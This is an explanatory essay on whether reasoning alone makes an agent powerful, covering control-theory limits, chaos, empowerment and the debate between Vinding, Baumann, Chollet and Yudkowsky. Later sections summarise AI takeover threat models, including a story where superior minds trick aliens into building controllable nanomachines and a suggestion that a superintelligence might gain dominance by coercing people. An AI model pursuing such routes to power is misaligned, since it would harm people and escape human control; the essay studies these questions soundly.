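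The first term on the right is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. Beyond that, the agent can remove at most one bit of entropy for each bit of information in its actions.

The simplest case is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, which the agent may flip or leave alone. If the agent can't see the switch, one bit of uncertainty about its final position remains whatever the agent does. Seeing the switch gives the agent one bit of information, which it can use to turn the switch off every time and remove that uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

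Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), prove the limit in roughly these steps:

1. Group all the cases by the action the agent takes. Within a group the agent always does the same thing, just as a blind agent would, so the entropy in that group falls by at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
2. Averaging over the groups gives $H(X'|C) \ge H(X|C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, where the bar means "given that one knows the action".
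3. Anyone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result, so $H(X') \ge H(X'|C)$.
4. Subtracting from $H(X)$ gives the limit, because $H(X) - H(X|C)$ is the mutual information by definition.

The groups in step 1 can be much narrower than the original range of cases, so the blind agent's best result has to cover every possible starting distribution. *Proof Explained*, a companion to the guide, warns that this detail is easy to miss.

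A game in the guide shows how the limit works with more than one bit. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and the player enters another string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its original string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The original string has 5 bits of entropy, and the best guess without seeing any digits lowers the output's entropy only to 4.94. Seeing the first digit lets the player lower it to 4.85, seeing four digits to 2.83, and seeing all five to 0.

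The fifth digit alone removes 2.83 bits of disorder. This is consistent with the limit, which applies to the total reduction rather than to each extra digit. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit from the most favourable starting distribution, so a player who sees five digits could remove at most 6 bits, and in fact removes 5. Having the information is not enough, because a player who sees all five digits but enters the opposite of each one removes nothing.

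An agent's reasoning determines how much of its sensor's information it turns into control. If an agent is trying to return a needle to zero and its reading is typically off by as much as the needle is, correcting by the full reading replaces the needle's deviation with the sensor's error and gains nothing. Touchette and Lloyd show that the agent should correct by only part of the reading, in this case half. That halves the variance (the average squared deviation) and lowers the entropy by half a bit, assuming that deviations and errors follow bell curves. The sensor supplies only half a bit of information, so no rule could lower the entropy further.

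Classical results on the limits of feedback applied mainly to simple controllers whose corrections are proportional to their inputs. According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), information-theoretic bounds hold for any controller that keeps a system stable using only past and present signals, including those trained by deep learning.

Entropy is a poor measure of success, however. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) describes an agent that has to go out suitably equipped for the weather, when rain and dry weather are equally likely. An agent that can't observe the weather can make the outcome perfectly predictable by staying at home, but then it always fails. This counts as a large fall in entropy, so Touchette and Lloyd's limit doesn't show that an agent needs information about the weather to succeed. The post proves a modified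 limit that measures distance from a goal, under which the agent does need information. A standard calculation shows that an agent that is properly equipped 99% of the time needs at least 0.92 bits about the weather.

### Chaos and prediction

Better sensors help much less with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error $\delta$ grows at rate $\lambda$, it reaches the largest tolerable size $\Delta$ after a time

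$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Making the sensor a thousand times finer divides $\delta$ by 1,000 and adds $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$, to the time over which predictions work. The next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts use this to argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some skills have low ceilings. Their standard example is weather forecasting. Beyond about 10 days ahead, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than guessing from the local historical climate. A better mind with the same measurements could improve the simulation, but it could not recover information missing from the measurements. It might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it rains in June, though in some systems these also change unpredictably.

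Another example from AI Impacts is pinball. A ball that hits a round bumper slightly to one side of the expected spot leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error widens on the way to the next bumper. Suppose the centres of ball and bumper are 4 centimetres apart when they touch, and the ball then travels 18 centimetres. For a nearly head-on hit, the error grows by a factor of $1 + 2 \times 18/4 = 10$. These dimensions are invented, but they give a rough idea of the scale:

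| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces until the error reaches 10 centimetres |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 0.1 micrometres, a thousand times finer | 6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 9 |

By then nobody can predict which bumper the ball will hit next, even with perfect knowledge of the laws of motion. Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale.

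Several commenters on the post reply that agents seldom need such forecasts. An expert pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the chaotic parts of the table. One commenter adds that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push in the right direction has large effects later. Another objects that this works only while the agent keeps intervening, and that a rival who can correct faster may cancel the push.

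Simulations by Touchette and Lloyd support both the reply and the objection. They used a simple chaotic rule, $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 - x_n)$, with $r$ close to 3.78. Without control, $x$ varies unpredictably. It would stay at about 0.7355 if it started exactly there, but the slightest error carries it away. The controller made small changes to $r$ whenever $x$ came near that value, and held it there from step 50 to step 150. When the controller switched off, $x$ immediately began to vary unpredictably again.

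Keeping $x$ near that value requires only modest precision. Very close to it, errors grow by a factor of about 1.8 per step, so to keep $x$ within a narrow interval, a controller has to measure it to within an interval a little over half as wide. This amounts to roughly 0.8 bits of new information per step, however long the control lasts. When $x$ moves freely, errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, so predicting $x$ a hundred steps ahead would require measuring its starting point about $1.5^{100}$ (more than $10^{17}$) times more finely than the accuracy needed in the prediction.

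Chaos therefore limits an agent mainly when the agent has to commit to an action in advance or loses contact with what it is controlling. A sailor can respond to gusts all day without knowing tomorrow's wind. The person in the yard has time for only one movement and can't correct it if the lion swerves.

### Measuring reach: empowerment

A ceiling applies to one goal at a time. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of an agent's influence that doesn't depend on a goal. They called it empowerment, and defined it as the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into its own later sensor readings:

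$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, or a whole sequence of actions, and $S'$ is what its sensors register afterwards. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions $p(a)$ over the actions, and its value is the capacity of the channel from the agent through the world and back to the agent. Touchette and Lloyd use a closely related quantity that measures, in bits, how accurately a controller's action fixes the resulting state.

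If the effect of each action is certain and sensors make no errors, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Situation | Different readings after one move | Empowerment in bits |
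|---|---|---|
| Open floor, sensor shows the exact square | 5 | 2.32 |
| Beside one wall, same sensor | 4 | 2.00 |
| In a corner, same sensor | 3 | 1.58 |
| In a cage of one square, same sensor | 1 | 0 |
| Open floor, sensor shows only the left or right half of the grid | 1 or 2 | At most 1 |

In the last row, the agent's body can still reach five squares, but its sensor gives the same reading for most of them. The agent gets the full bit only beside the line between the two halves, where a move changes the reading. More time increases the agent's empowerment. With two moves and the exact sensor, it can reach 13 squares on an open floor, which gives 3.70 bits.

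An agent that can reach many squares but can't control which one it lands on has an empowerment of 0. This happens on a floor so slippery that every action sends the agent to a random neighbouring square. The agent's skill at choosing actions doesn't affect its empowerment, because the formula already takes the maximum over all the ways it could choose. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent's body and surroundings allow, for a given state of knowledge.

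That state of knowledge can matter a great deal. *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* gives the example of a system that accepts a million-bit message, but only from someone who enters a random 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess the password can expect to get about a billionth of a bit through, while one that knows the password can send about a million bits. So 50 bits of observation can give an agent far more than 50 bits of influence. Touchette and Lloyd's limit still holds, because it concerns how much disorder an agent removes, whereas the example measures how many different results the agent can choose to produce.

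The same would be true of a locked gun cabinet in the yard. Knowing its four-digit code could make the difference between life and death, but only because somebody had already put a gun and a lock there. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* makes the general point that knowledge yields such large gains only where the world is already arranged to allow it.

Empowerment measures how many options an agent has, regardless of their value. If a door gives the agent on the open floor a sixth square to move to, its empowerment rises from 2.32 to 2.58 bits. When looking only one move ahead, the increase would be the same if the sixth square led into a second lion's den. An agent with higher empowerment therefore may not have a better chance of reaching any particular goal, although theorists of power-seeking argue that keeping options open serves many different goals.

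The time span also affects the result, and a short one can hide the fact that a position is hopeless. Half a second before the lion lands, the person can still choose which way to step, so their empowerment over that half second is positive. But every choice leads to the same death within a minute, so their empowerment over the full minute is 0.

### Plasticity, the mirror image

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence its later observations. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), David Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the reverse: how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. They measure both with a generalized form of directed information, which tracks how one series of events influences later events in another.

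A weathervane that registers only the wind's direction has plasticity without empowerment, because the wind turns it but its turning does not change the wind. Someone who flips a light switch at random influences what they see but does not respond to it. In the lion example, a person who always shouts has no plasticity with respect to the lion's mood. A person who shouts at nervous lions and lies still for bold ones has one bit of plasticity, which raises their chance of survival from 0.30 to 0.50.

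Abel and colleagues' main result is that plasticity and empowerment are in tension, so designing an agent for one can reduce the other. Roughly, the more an agent's observations determine its actions, the less its actions can independently shape its observations. Plasticity has the same gap as empowerment, since it measures how much an agent responds, not how well. A person who lies still for nervous lions and shouts at bold ones also has one bit of plasticity, but survives with probability 0.05.

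## The view that bodies, tools and circumstances matter more than reasoning

Every agent is limited in what it can achieve, but that does not explain why humans now have so much more power than lions. Baumann, Vinding and several other writers think people attribute too much of this difference to reasoning ability.

Vinding attributes humans' advantage to upright walking, vocal cords, hands capable of fine movements, and a brain that can acquire culture. Together these allowed people to develop tools that mostly spare them from going near lions. He calls the brain "a necessary but, for virtually all of our purposes, insufficient subset" of the tools behind human achievement. He uses the word "tool" broadly enough to say it is "tools all the way down", since he counts RNA as a tool that built DNA, DNA as a tool that built the structures of the brain, and those structures as tools too. He still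 accepts that inborn differences in mental ability matter in many situations.

Baumann emphasizes the work of other people. "An individual human without technology and a lion rule the Earth equally little," he writes. Billions of people, living and dead, have made today's humans more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge, and lions have had no such help.

Calling the brain necessary but insufficient does not say how much it matters, and there may be no single answer. The earlier survival chances for the yard, set side by side, show why:

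| | Chooses at random | Reasons perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| No door | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Open door | 0.39 | 0.95 |

A person with both the door and perfect reasoning gains 0.75 over a person with neither. The door alone adds 0.19 and perfect reasoning alone adds 0.10. The other 0.46 appears only when the person has both, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Whichever is added last will therefore seem to account for most of the gain.

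### Humans and chimpanzees

People who expect a superhuman reasoner to be extremely powerful often argue that, since humans are smarter and far more powerful than chimpanzees, something smarter than humans would be far more powerful again. David Chapman objects in his book *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. The gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better inborn intelligence.

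Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, tells a similar history in more detail. He grants that individual humans beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks, though he says chimpanzees have better working memory. He stresses that humans can learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate closely within their groups. These abilities led to a language for complex ideas and a technology that each generation improves, both of which chimpanzees lack entirely. Both developed gradually, among people who could presumably have learned modern science if anyone had taught it to them.

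Chapman probably overstates his case, since people had crossed the sea to Australia by about 50,000 years ago, which no chimpanzee could have done. He is right that a brain that stayed much the same cannot by itself explain why human power rose, but it may still explain why chimpanzee power did not rise too. If one savings account pays 1% interest a year, another pays nothing, and each starts with \$100, they hold about \$110 and \$100 after ten years, but about \$2 million and \$100 after a thousand. A brain that can build on what others have learned might likewise make little difference for many generations and an enormous one later. Gloor adds, in the conversation with Baumann, that even a society that tried as hard as it could to educate chimpanzees would not get them very far.

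Vinding can accept this, because he already calls the brain necessary. He also claims that the step from no science to some science can happen only once. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could improve those predictions only slightly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute challenges this claim with an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, had written an essay that year against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own intelligence faster and faster. Yudkowsky writes that people in 1517 would not have recognized the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature. He thinks a similar but much larger gap separates humans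 from chimpanzees.

People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the example supports Vinding's emphasis on culture at least as well as Yudkowsky's emphasis on brains. But it also shows that unrepeatable steps aren't the only ones that matter, because an army from 2017 would easily defeat one from 1517 even though people in both years had language, mathematics and cumulative technology.

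*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the comparison with chimpanzees is a sample of one, which weakens it as evidence for either side. Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, speech, hands, cooperation and culture all at once, so comparing just these two species can't show how much each difference contributed.

### Extinct animals and tools for lions

Gloor's main historical evidence against Baumann is that early humans drove large animals to extinction on several continents, long before guns existed. Researchers still disagree about how far humans were responsible. In the Americas, many large mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, disappeared as the last ice age ended, so it is hard to separate the effects of hunting from those of a changing climate. The evidence that humans were responsible is much stronger on some islands. New Zealand's moa, which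 were giant flightless birds, died out within a few centuries of people's arrival, without a comparable change in climate.

Where humans were responsible, the extinctions show that they had great power before modern technology, but not that this power came from reasoning rather than tools, because the hunters had spears, fire and each other's help. Baumann also objects to treating a species as an agent. Humans moved into a new ecological niche, and animals that had not adapted to it died out, but nobody chose that result the way a person chooses an action.

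As Gloor points out, a lion could do nothing with a weapon, but a lion has no hands, so this tells us little about its reasoning. A chimpanzee, which has hands, is a better test. Gloor asks Baumann whether lions could make humans miserable in a world full of tools made for lions. Baumann says this is physically possible, at least for chimpanzees or elephants, though nobody would have a reason to build such tools. Vinding's example is powerful armour, which a lion could benefit from without understanding it.

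Somebody would still have to design the armour, which supports the reply that culture is itself a product of reasoning. MIRI argued in its answer to Chollet that human civilization had no outside teacher and so must have taught itself. Vinding would agree that people did the thinking, but he attributes the result to networks of people and the things they built, because a brain in isolation achieves little. The two sides disagree about whether one very good reasoner could do quickly what took many ordinary people thousands of years.

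Yudkowsky uses board games as evidence that it could. People developed the art of Go over many generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

Both examples show that one reasoner can sometimes replace many others. But a Go program knows the rules exactly and can play a practice game in moments, while an early human trying to invent a better spear had to find the wood, make the spear and risk using it. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players.

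### Cats and emus

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), Maciej Cegłowski anticipates the complaint that Hawking's disability makes the cat carrier story, described earlier, an unfair example. He replies that an artificial intelligence would also start without a body, on a server, and would have to talk people into doing things for it. He then replaces Hawking with Einstein, whom he describes as burly. If the cat refuses to go into the carrier, Einstein has to use force, and his knowledge of physics doesn't help.

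Most cat owners eventually get their cats to the vet, often with food or a towel. Einstein could do the same, and unlike the person in the yard, he has time to try again. The example therefore supports only Cegłowski's modest conclusion that a clever agent with a body might struggle to get others to do what it wants.

Cegłowski also describes Australia's campaign against emus in the 1930s, in which soldiers with machine guns failed to kill enough of the birds to protect farmers' crops because the emus scattered. The soldiers had better reasoning and better weapons than the emus, so the example shows that circumstances can make an agent fail despite both advantages, not that tools matter more than reasoning. Bounties and fences later worked better, which suggests that the original plan was also poor.

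### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet makes a more radical argument, that intelligence itself depends on having a particular body and setting. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days, since a human brain comes prepared for hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He also cites children who grew up without human company and could not later learn language. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. If he is right, an unsuitable body can prevent an agent from becoming a good reasoner.

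Yudkowsky replies that people regularly learn to control things evolution never prepared them for, such as cars and aeroplanes, and could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console. Human children have nearly always had adults around them, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop without adults. The example of children who grow up alone therefore does not prove that such a brain is impossible. Yudkowsky also points out that needing some experience of a new body does not mean needing a lot. If an agent could learn to use an octopus's body in three days, the need for experience would hardly limit it.

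Chollet also argues that if brains determined what people can do, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems that seemed unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" All three solved problems that had defeated others, though none took over the world. Yudkowsky adds that no human has a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. We therefore can't learn what such a brain could do by comparing people with one another.

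### Problems that thought alone does not solve

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking, because the papers don't contain enough data. Biologists have to run experiments, and cells take days, months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Computer simulations can help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, so researchers have to check them against the real thing.

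Kelly is right that sensors limit an agent, but how much they slow it depends partly on how the agent chooses its experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 substances cures a disease, and each test takes a month. Someone who tests them one at a time may need 999 months, or about 83 years. If one test can cover a mixture of substances, a better reasoner can test half of them at once, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, and find the cure in ten months. With enough laboratories, that reasoner can design ten mixtures in advance and test them all in the same month. Better reasoning can't reduce the time below one month, because the researchers have to wait for at least one result. Kelly accepts that artificial intelligence can speed up science by narrowing the options.

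Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even if a million times as many agents worked on better software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel, which uses its faster chips to design still faster ones. That feedback did not produce runaway growth, and Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company became larger. Yudkowsky replies that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy kept growing when it ran short of some input.

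A simple formula shows what they disagree about. Suppose thinking takes up a share $s$ of the time a project needs, and the rest goes on waiting, building and testing. If thinking becomes $k$ times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If thinking takes half of a project's time, making it a thousand times faster doesn't quite double the project's speed. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, which would require thinking to take up about 98% of the time. He also expects the faster researchers to choose experiments that need less computing, which would raise thinking's share. Kelly's examples suggest a much lower share in biology, so both could be right about the fields they discuss.

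### Power instead of intelligence

More recent versions of this view focus on power instead of intelligence. According to the summary of Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023), an audio version of a chapter by Chapman, superintelligence should frighten us only to the extent that it gives a machine superpowers. In his essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks this implication shows that something is wrong with the definition.

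Legg and Hutter could reply that Stalin's success in one setting is weak evidence of his score on their measure, which averages over a vast range of environments. In the yard, he would have died like anyone else. This defends their definition, but it also supports Patel's point that a person's power depends heavily on their position.

Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the trust and authority to make many people work together. Donald Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority, and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. Physicists are better at abstract reasoning than most politicians, but they don't hold the most power. Strategy games such as Go are a misleading guide to power, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning and little else.

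None of this shows that reasoning contributes little to power. Nearly all politicians can reason well enough to do their jobs, so other qualities may decide which of them rise to the top. Patel himself thinks intelligence matters a great deal for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and this helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with individuals' income but strongly with nations' success. These correlations do not show that IQ causes success, since wealthier countries can also afford the food and schooling that raise test scores.

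A reader responding to Patel's essay argued that the contrast between individuals and groups does not apply to artificial intelligence, because one system can run as thousands of nearly identical copies that work together. If so, the system would not have to win the trust of collaborators the way a physicist would, but it would still need access to the computers that run its copies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also argue that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system. In a September 2025 guide to their work, they argue that a machine could not remove these limits by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernizing it are obvious. A better design alone would not fix this, because organizations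 also have to agree to adopt it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that artificial intelligence resembles past technologies, since the effects might be gradual only at first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that artificial intelligence will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think that teams of experts with simple computer tools already come close to the best that anyone could do with the available data. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to expect human brains to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant unaided brains and were comparing artificial intelligence with trained people who have tools.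 They think human abilities are special because people master tools, including artificial intelligence itself.

### Where the agent ends and its tools begin

Many of these arguments depend on what counts as part of the agent. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address, whereas Inga recalls it from memory. Because Otto always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what it says, Clark and Chalmers concluded that it is part of his mind, just as Inga's memory is part of hers.

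David Abel and colleagues, whose work on plasticity appeared in the previous section, made a related claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference, which includes a boundary between the system and its environment. Moving the boundary in the lion example changes the description of the agent without changing any of the facts:

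| What counts as the agent | What belongs to its surroundings | How it fares against lions |
|---|---|---|
| A brain | Limbs, weapons, other people | It can do nothing by itself |
| An unarmed person | Weapons, other people | It usually loses to a hungry lion at close range |
| A person holding a loaded rifle they can use | Other people | It often wins, given some warning |
| Humanity, with its tools and knowledge | The natural world | It dominates lions as a species |

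Vinding's head without limbs belongs in the first row, and Baumann's human without technology in the second. Yudkowsky compares whole civilizations, as in the last row, when he points out that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. These claims are compatible because they describe different agents. Baumann and Gloor also disagree about whether to call tools part of people's intelligence or part of their surroundings, though both suspect that this part of their dispute is mostly about words. Alexander's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor becomes much smaller once they specify which tools the human forecasters may use.

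People who agree that the agent is a single machine, and that the internet is outside it, can still disagree about how much of other people's work a very good reasoner could replace. For example, they may disagree about whether it could learn a surgeon's skills from written sources, or how many experiments it would need to cure a disease. Baumann thinks such a machine could plausibly use knowledge that people have written down, but would have more trouble with unwritten knowledge and with tools that require a body. Even so, he gives a machine smarter than humans a decent chance of achieving dominance, perhaps by coercing people into doing what it could not do itself.

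Gloor thinks that a superior reasoner's advantage grows as society develops more tools. Vinding gives three reasons to doubt this: the reasoner's rivals would also be more capable, it would have more technology to master before it could take over, and people would know more about the dangers and how to counter them. Whether these reasons hold depends on how quickly the rivals can use their tools and knowledge, since a rifle in a distant cupboard does not help someone when a lion is one second away.

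## The view that a good enough reasoner can get what it lacks

Writers who rate reasoning highly point out that people once lacked nearly everything they now use, and got it by working out how. The physicist David Deutsch argues from the laws of nature that a good enough reasoner can get what it lacks, and Yudkowsky argues for the same view from human history. Other theorists add that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to become more capable.

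### Deutsch on what the laws of nature allow

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch claims that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, sets out the argument more technically. It runs roughly like this:

1. The laws of nature either forbid a physical transformation or allow it.
2. Suppose they allow it, but some obstacle would stop people from bringing it about whatever they knew.
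3. An obstacle that no knowledge could ever overcome would be a regularity of nature, so a true statement of it would be a law of nature.
4. That law would forbid the transformation, which contradicts step 2.
5. So if the laws allow a transformation, the right knowledge is enough to bring it about, to any accuracy short of perfection.

Deutsch uses "knowledge" to mean information that, once physically embodied, tends to cause itself to persist, like the information in genes and useful books. An excellent reasoner may lack the knowledge a task needs, and would then have to create it by guessing and testing.

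Knowledge also needs something to carry out the transformation. Deutsch defines a constructor as anything that can cause a physical change and remain able to cause it again. A factory is roughly one. A universal constructor would be a machine that could be programmed to do anything any other programmable constructor could. Deutsch finds it plausible that one could exist, because a robot with humanlike hands could follow any building instructions that human engineers could. If other beings could do things that humans couldn't, they could build a robot too, and the two robots together could do both sets of tasks. He conjectures that the possibility of a universal constructor can be proved from the principles of his theory. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) still describes such a proof as expected.

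In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), a podcast interview, Deutsch imagines sending such a machine to a nearly empty region of space between galaxies. It would collect hydrogen, turn it into heavier elements and build a space station with people in it, who would continue the work. The region would stay nearly empty unless someone sent the machine, so even in this example the agent starts with a very capable tool.

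The exact wording of Deutsch's claim matters in the lion example. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's page of extracts from the book, quotes a version about transformations "to be performed in a given time with given resources". In the yard, the transformation is getting the person to safety within a second, using only their body and whatever is lying around. If physics rules that out, Deutsch's claim remains true but doesn't help the person. People solved the problem of lions long ago, when they had no such deadline and could draw on the whole world's materials.

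Harris tested the claim with a similar case, in which two surgeons are on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, but they have no instruments, and everything on the island is as soft as cheese. Deutsch conceded that there might be no knowledge on the island that could save the friend. He also said that if he were in Oxford in December without any technology, he would die within hours and could do nothing to prevent it.

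*Constructor Theory* defines a task as only the transformation itself, such as removing the appendix with the instruments supplied. Deutsch calls the version that includes making the tools and finding the materials "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who ordered his slaves to find their own materials for bricks. The surgeons would face the pharaonic version, as would someone who had to shoot the lion starting from a bare yard instead of with a loaded rifle. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions.

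Harris also asked whether the argument was just a clever tautology. The worry is reasonable, because Deutsch counts accidents of location, such as being on an island without metal, as restrictions imposed by the laws of nature. This makes step 3 hard to dispute, but anyone in a particular place with a deadline can rely less on step 5. Deutsch replies that the argument does explain something. He says that if a transformation were allowed but forever out of reach, the laws of nature would not explain why, though he admits he can't prove this.

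His claim is most informative when there is no deadline and materials are plentiful. For example, he says that if people could never leave the solar system, some unknown constant of nature would have to set that boundary. He predicts which obstacles people will meet, but not that they will overcome them all, since they may not create the necessary knowledge in time.

Deutsch thinks ordinary reasoners have this power too. He told Harris that human brains, like all general-purpose computers, can process information in any way that is physically possible, given enough memory and time. On this view, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not understand anything that people can't. Yudkowsky thinks differences between minds matter much more.

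### Yudkowsky on soft animals with guns

In his MIRI essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine watching humanity's ancestors millions of years ago, when they had soft fingers and other animals had claws, shells or venom. An observer could have argued that these ancestors would never use steel, because their hands couldn't break rock and their bodies couldn't get hot enough to melt metal. The observer would have been right about their bodies but would have overlooked indirect routes, such as using fire to make charcoal and charcoal to smelt iron. Humans went on to make guns and walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky complains that people who call intelligence no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees".

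An observer would overlook such routes because there are too many possible sequences of actions to examine. An animal with ten possible actions at each step has 100 possible sequences of two steps and $10^{20}$ of twenty. Nearly all of these sequences achieve nothing, though, so their number alone does not mean that a useful one exists.

Early humans' bodies were also better than this description suggests. Besides having the skilful hands that Vinding emphasizes, people could sweat, which let them run long distances in the heat. An equally intelligent animal with flippers might never have lit a fire. Humans also needed a very long time and a great many people to develop steel, and lions killed some of those people along the way. The history therefore shows that an animal's present body is a poor guide to what its descendants may eventually do, but it is much weaker evidence about what one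 individual can do soon.

Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *That Alien Message*, makes a similar argument about sensors. In the story, humanity is much cleverer than it is now, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about six weeks, people have received four million bits, which form a single picture of a universe with different physics. The next picture arrives ten years later. From a few pictures, scientists work out much of that universe's physics and begin to suspect that beings there are running our world as a simulation. The humans eventually persuade these slow-witted aliens to give them access to the alien internet. They then order substances from alien laboratories and trick one of the aliens into mixing the vials, which produces tiny machines that the humans control. All this takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the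 aliens.

Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but he objects to the assumption that the limit must be close to what humans manage. In his best-known example, a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames could not confirm it, because at the Earth's surface Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which over a fall of five centimetres is less than the width of an atom.

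The humans in the story think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. At that rate, a person with one second before the lion arrives would have about 1,900 years to think. They could consider every possible movement and choose the exact moment to make it. Their legs would be no faster, so they would still die if no movement could save them. The humans in the story escape because the aliens have already built a network and laboratories, and because one alien is willing to help.

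In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, apply this thinking to artificial intelligence. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would defeat humanity, and that we can expect this without knowing how, just as we can expect a strong chess program to beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. The comparison assumes that the program starts with enough pieces.

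### Options nobody has listed

Yudkowsky's examples also suggest caution about calling a position hopeless, since an observer may have overlooked some options. The more likely a search was to find a way out if there was one, the more its failure suggests that there is none.

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a way out exists, and let $d$ be the probability that the observer would find it if it did. If the observer finds nothing, the probability that a way out exists falls to

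$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With some invented figures, this gives:

| Situation | $p$ | $d$ | Probability of a way out after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare yard, with one second left | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| A cluttered farmyard, with an hour left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Early humans trying to get steel, with millions of years left | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.497 |

The observer of early humans had almost no chance of spotting the route to steel, so failing to see one was almost no evidence that none existed. But in the bare yard with the lion, a person has time for only a few movements, and people know a good deal about lions, so failing to find a way out is strong evidence that none exists.

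A real yard might contain things that a short description leaves out. The person might squeeze into a drain too narrow for the lion, climb a pipe, throw sand in its eyes or give it meat from a shopping bag. The lion might have grown up among people and be less dangerous than it looks. Each possibility depends on an object, a gap or a fact about the lion, and if that is missing, thinking harder won't create it. So the argument about unlisted options is a reason for the observer to be less certain and for the person to keep looking while there is time, but it does not show that a way out exists.

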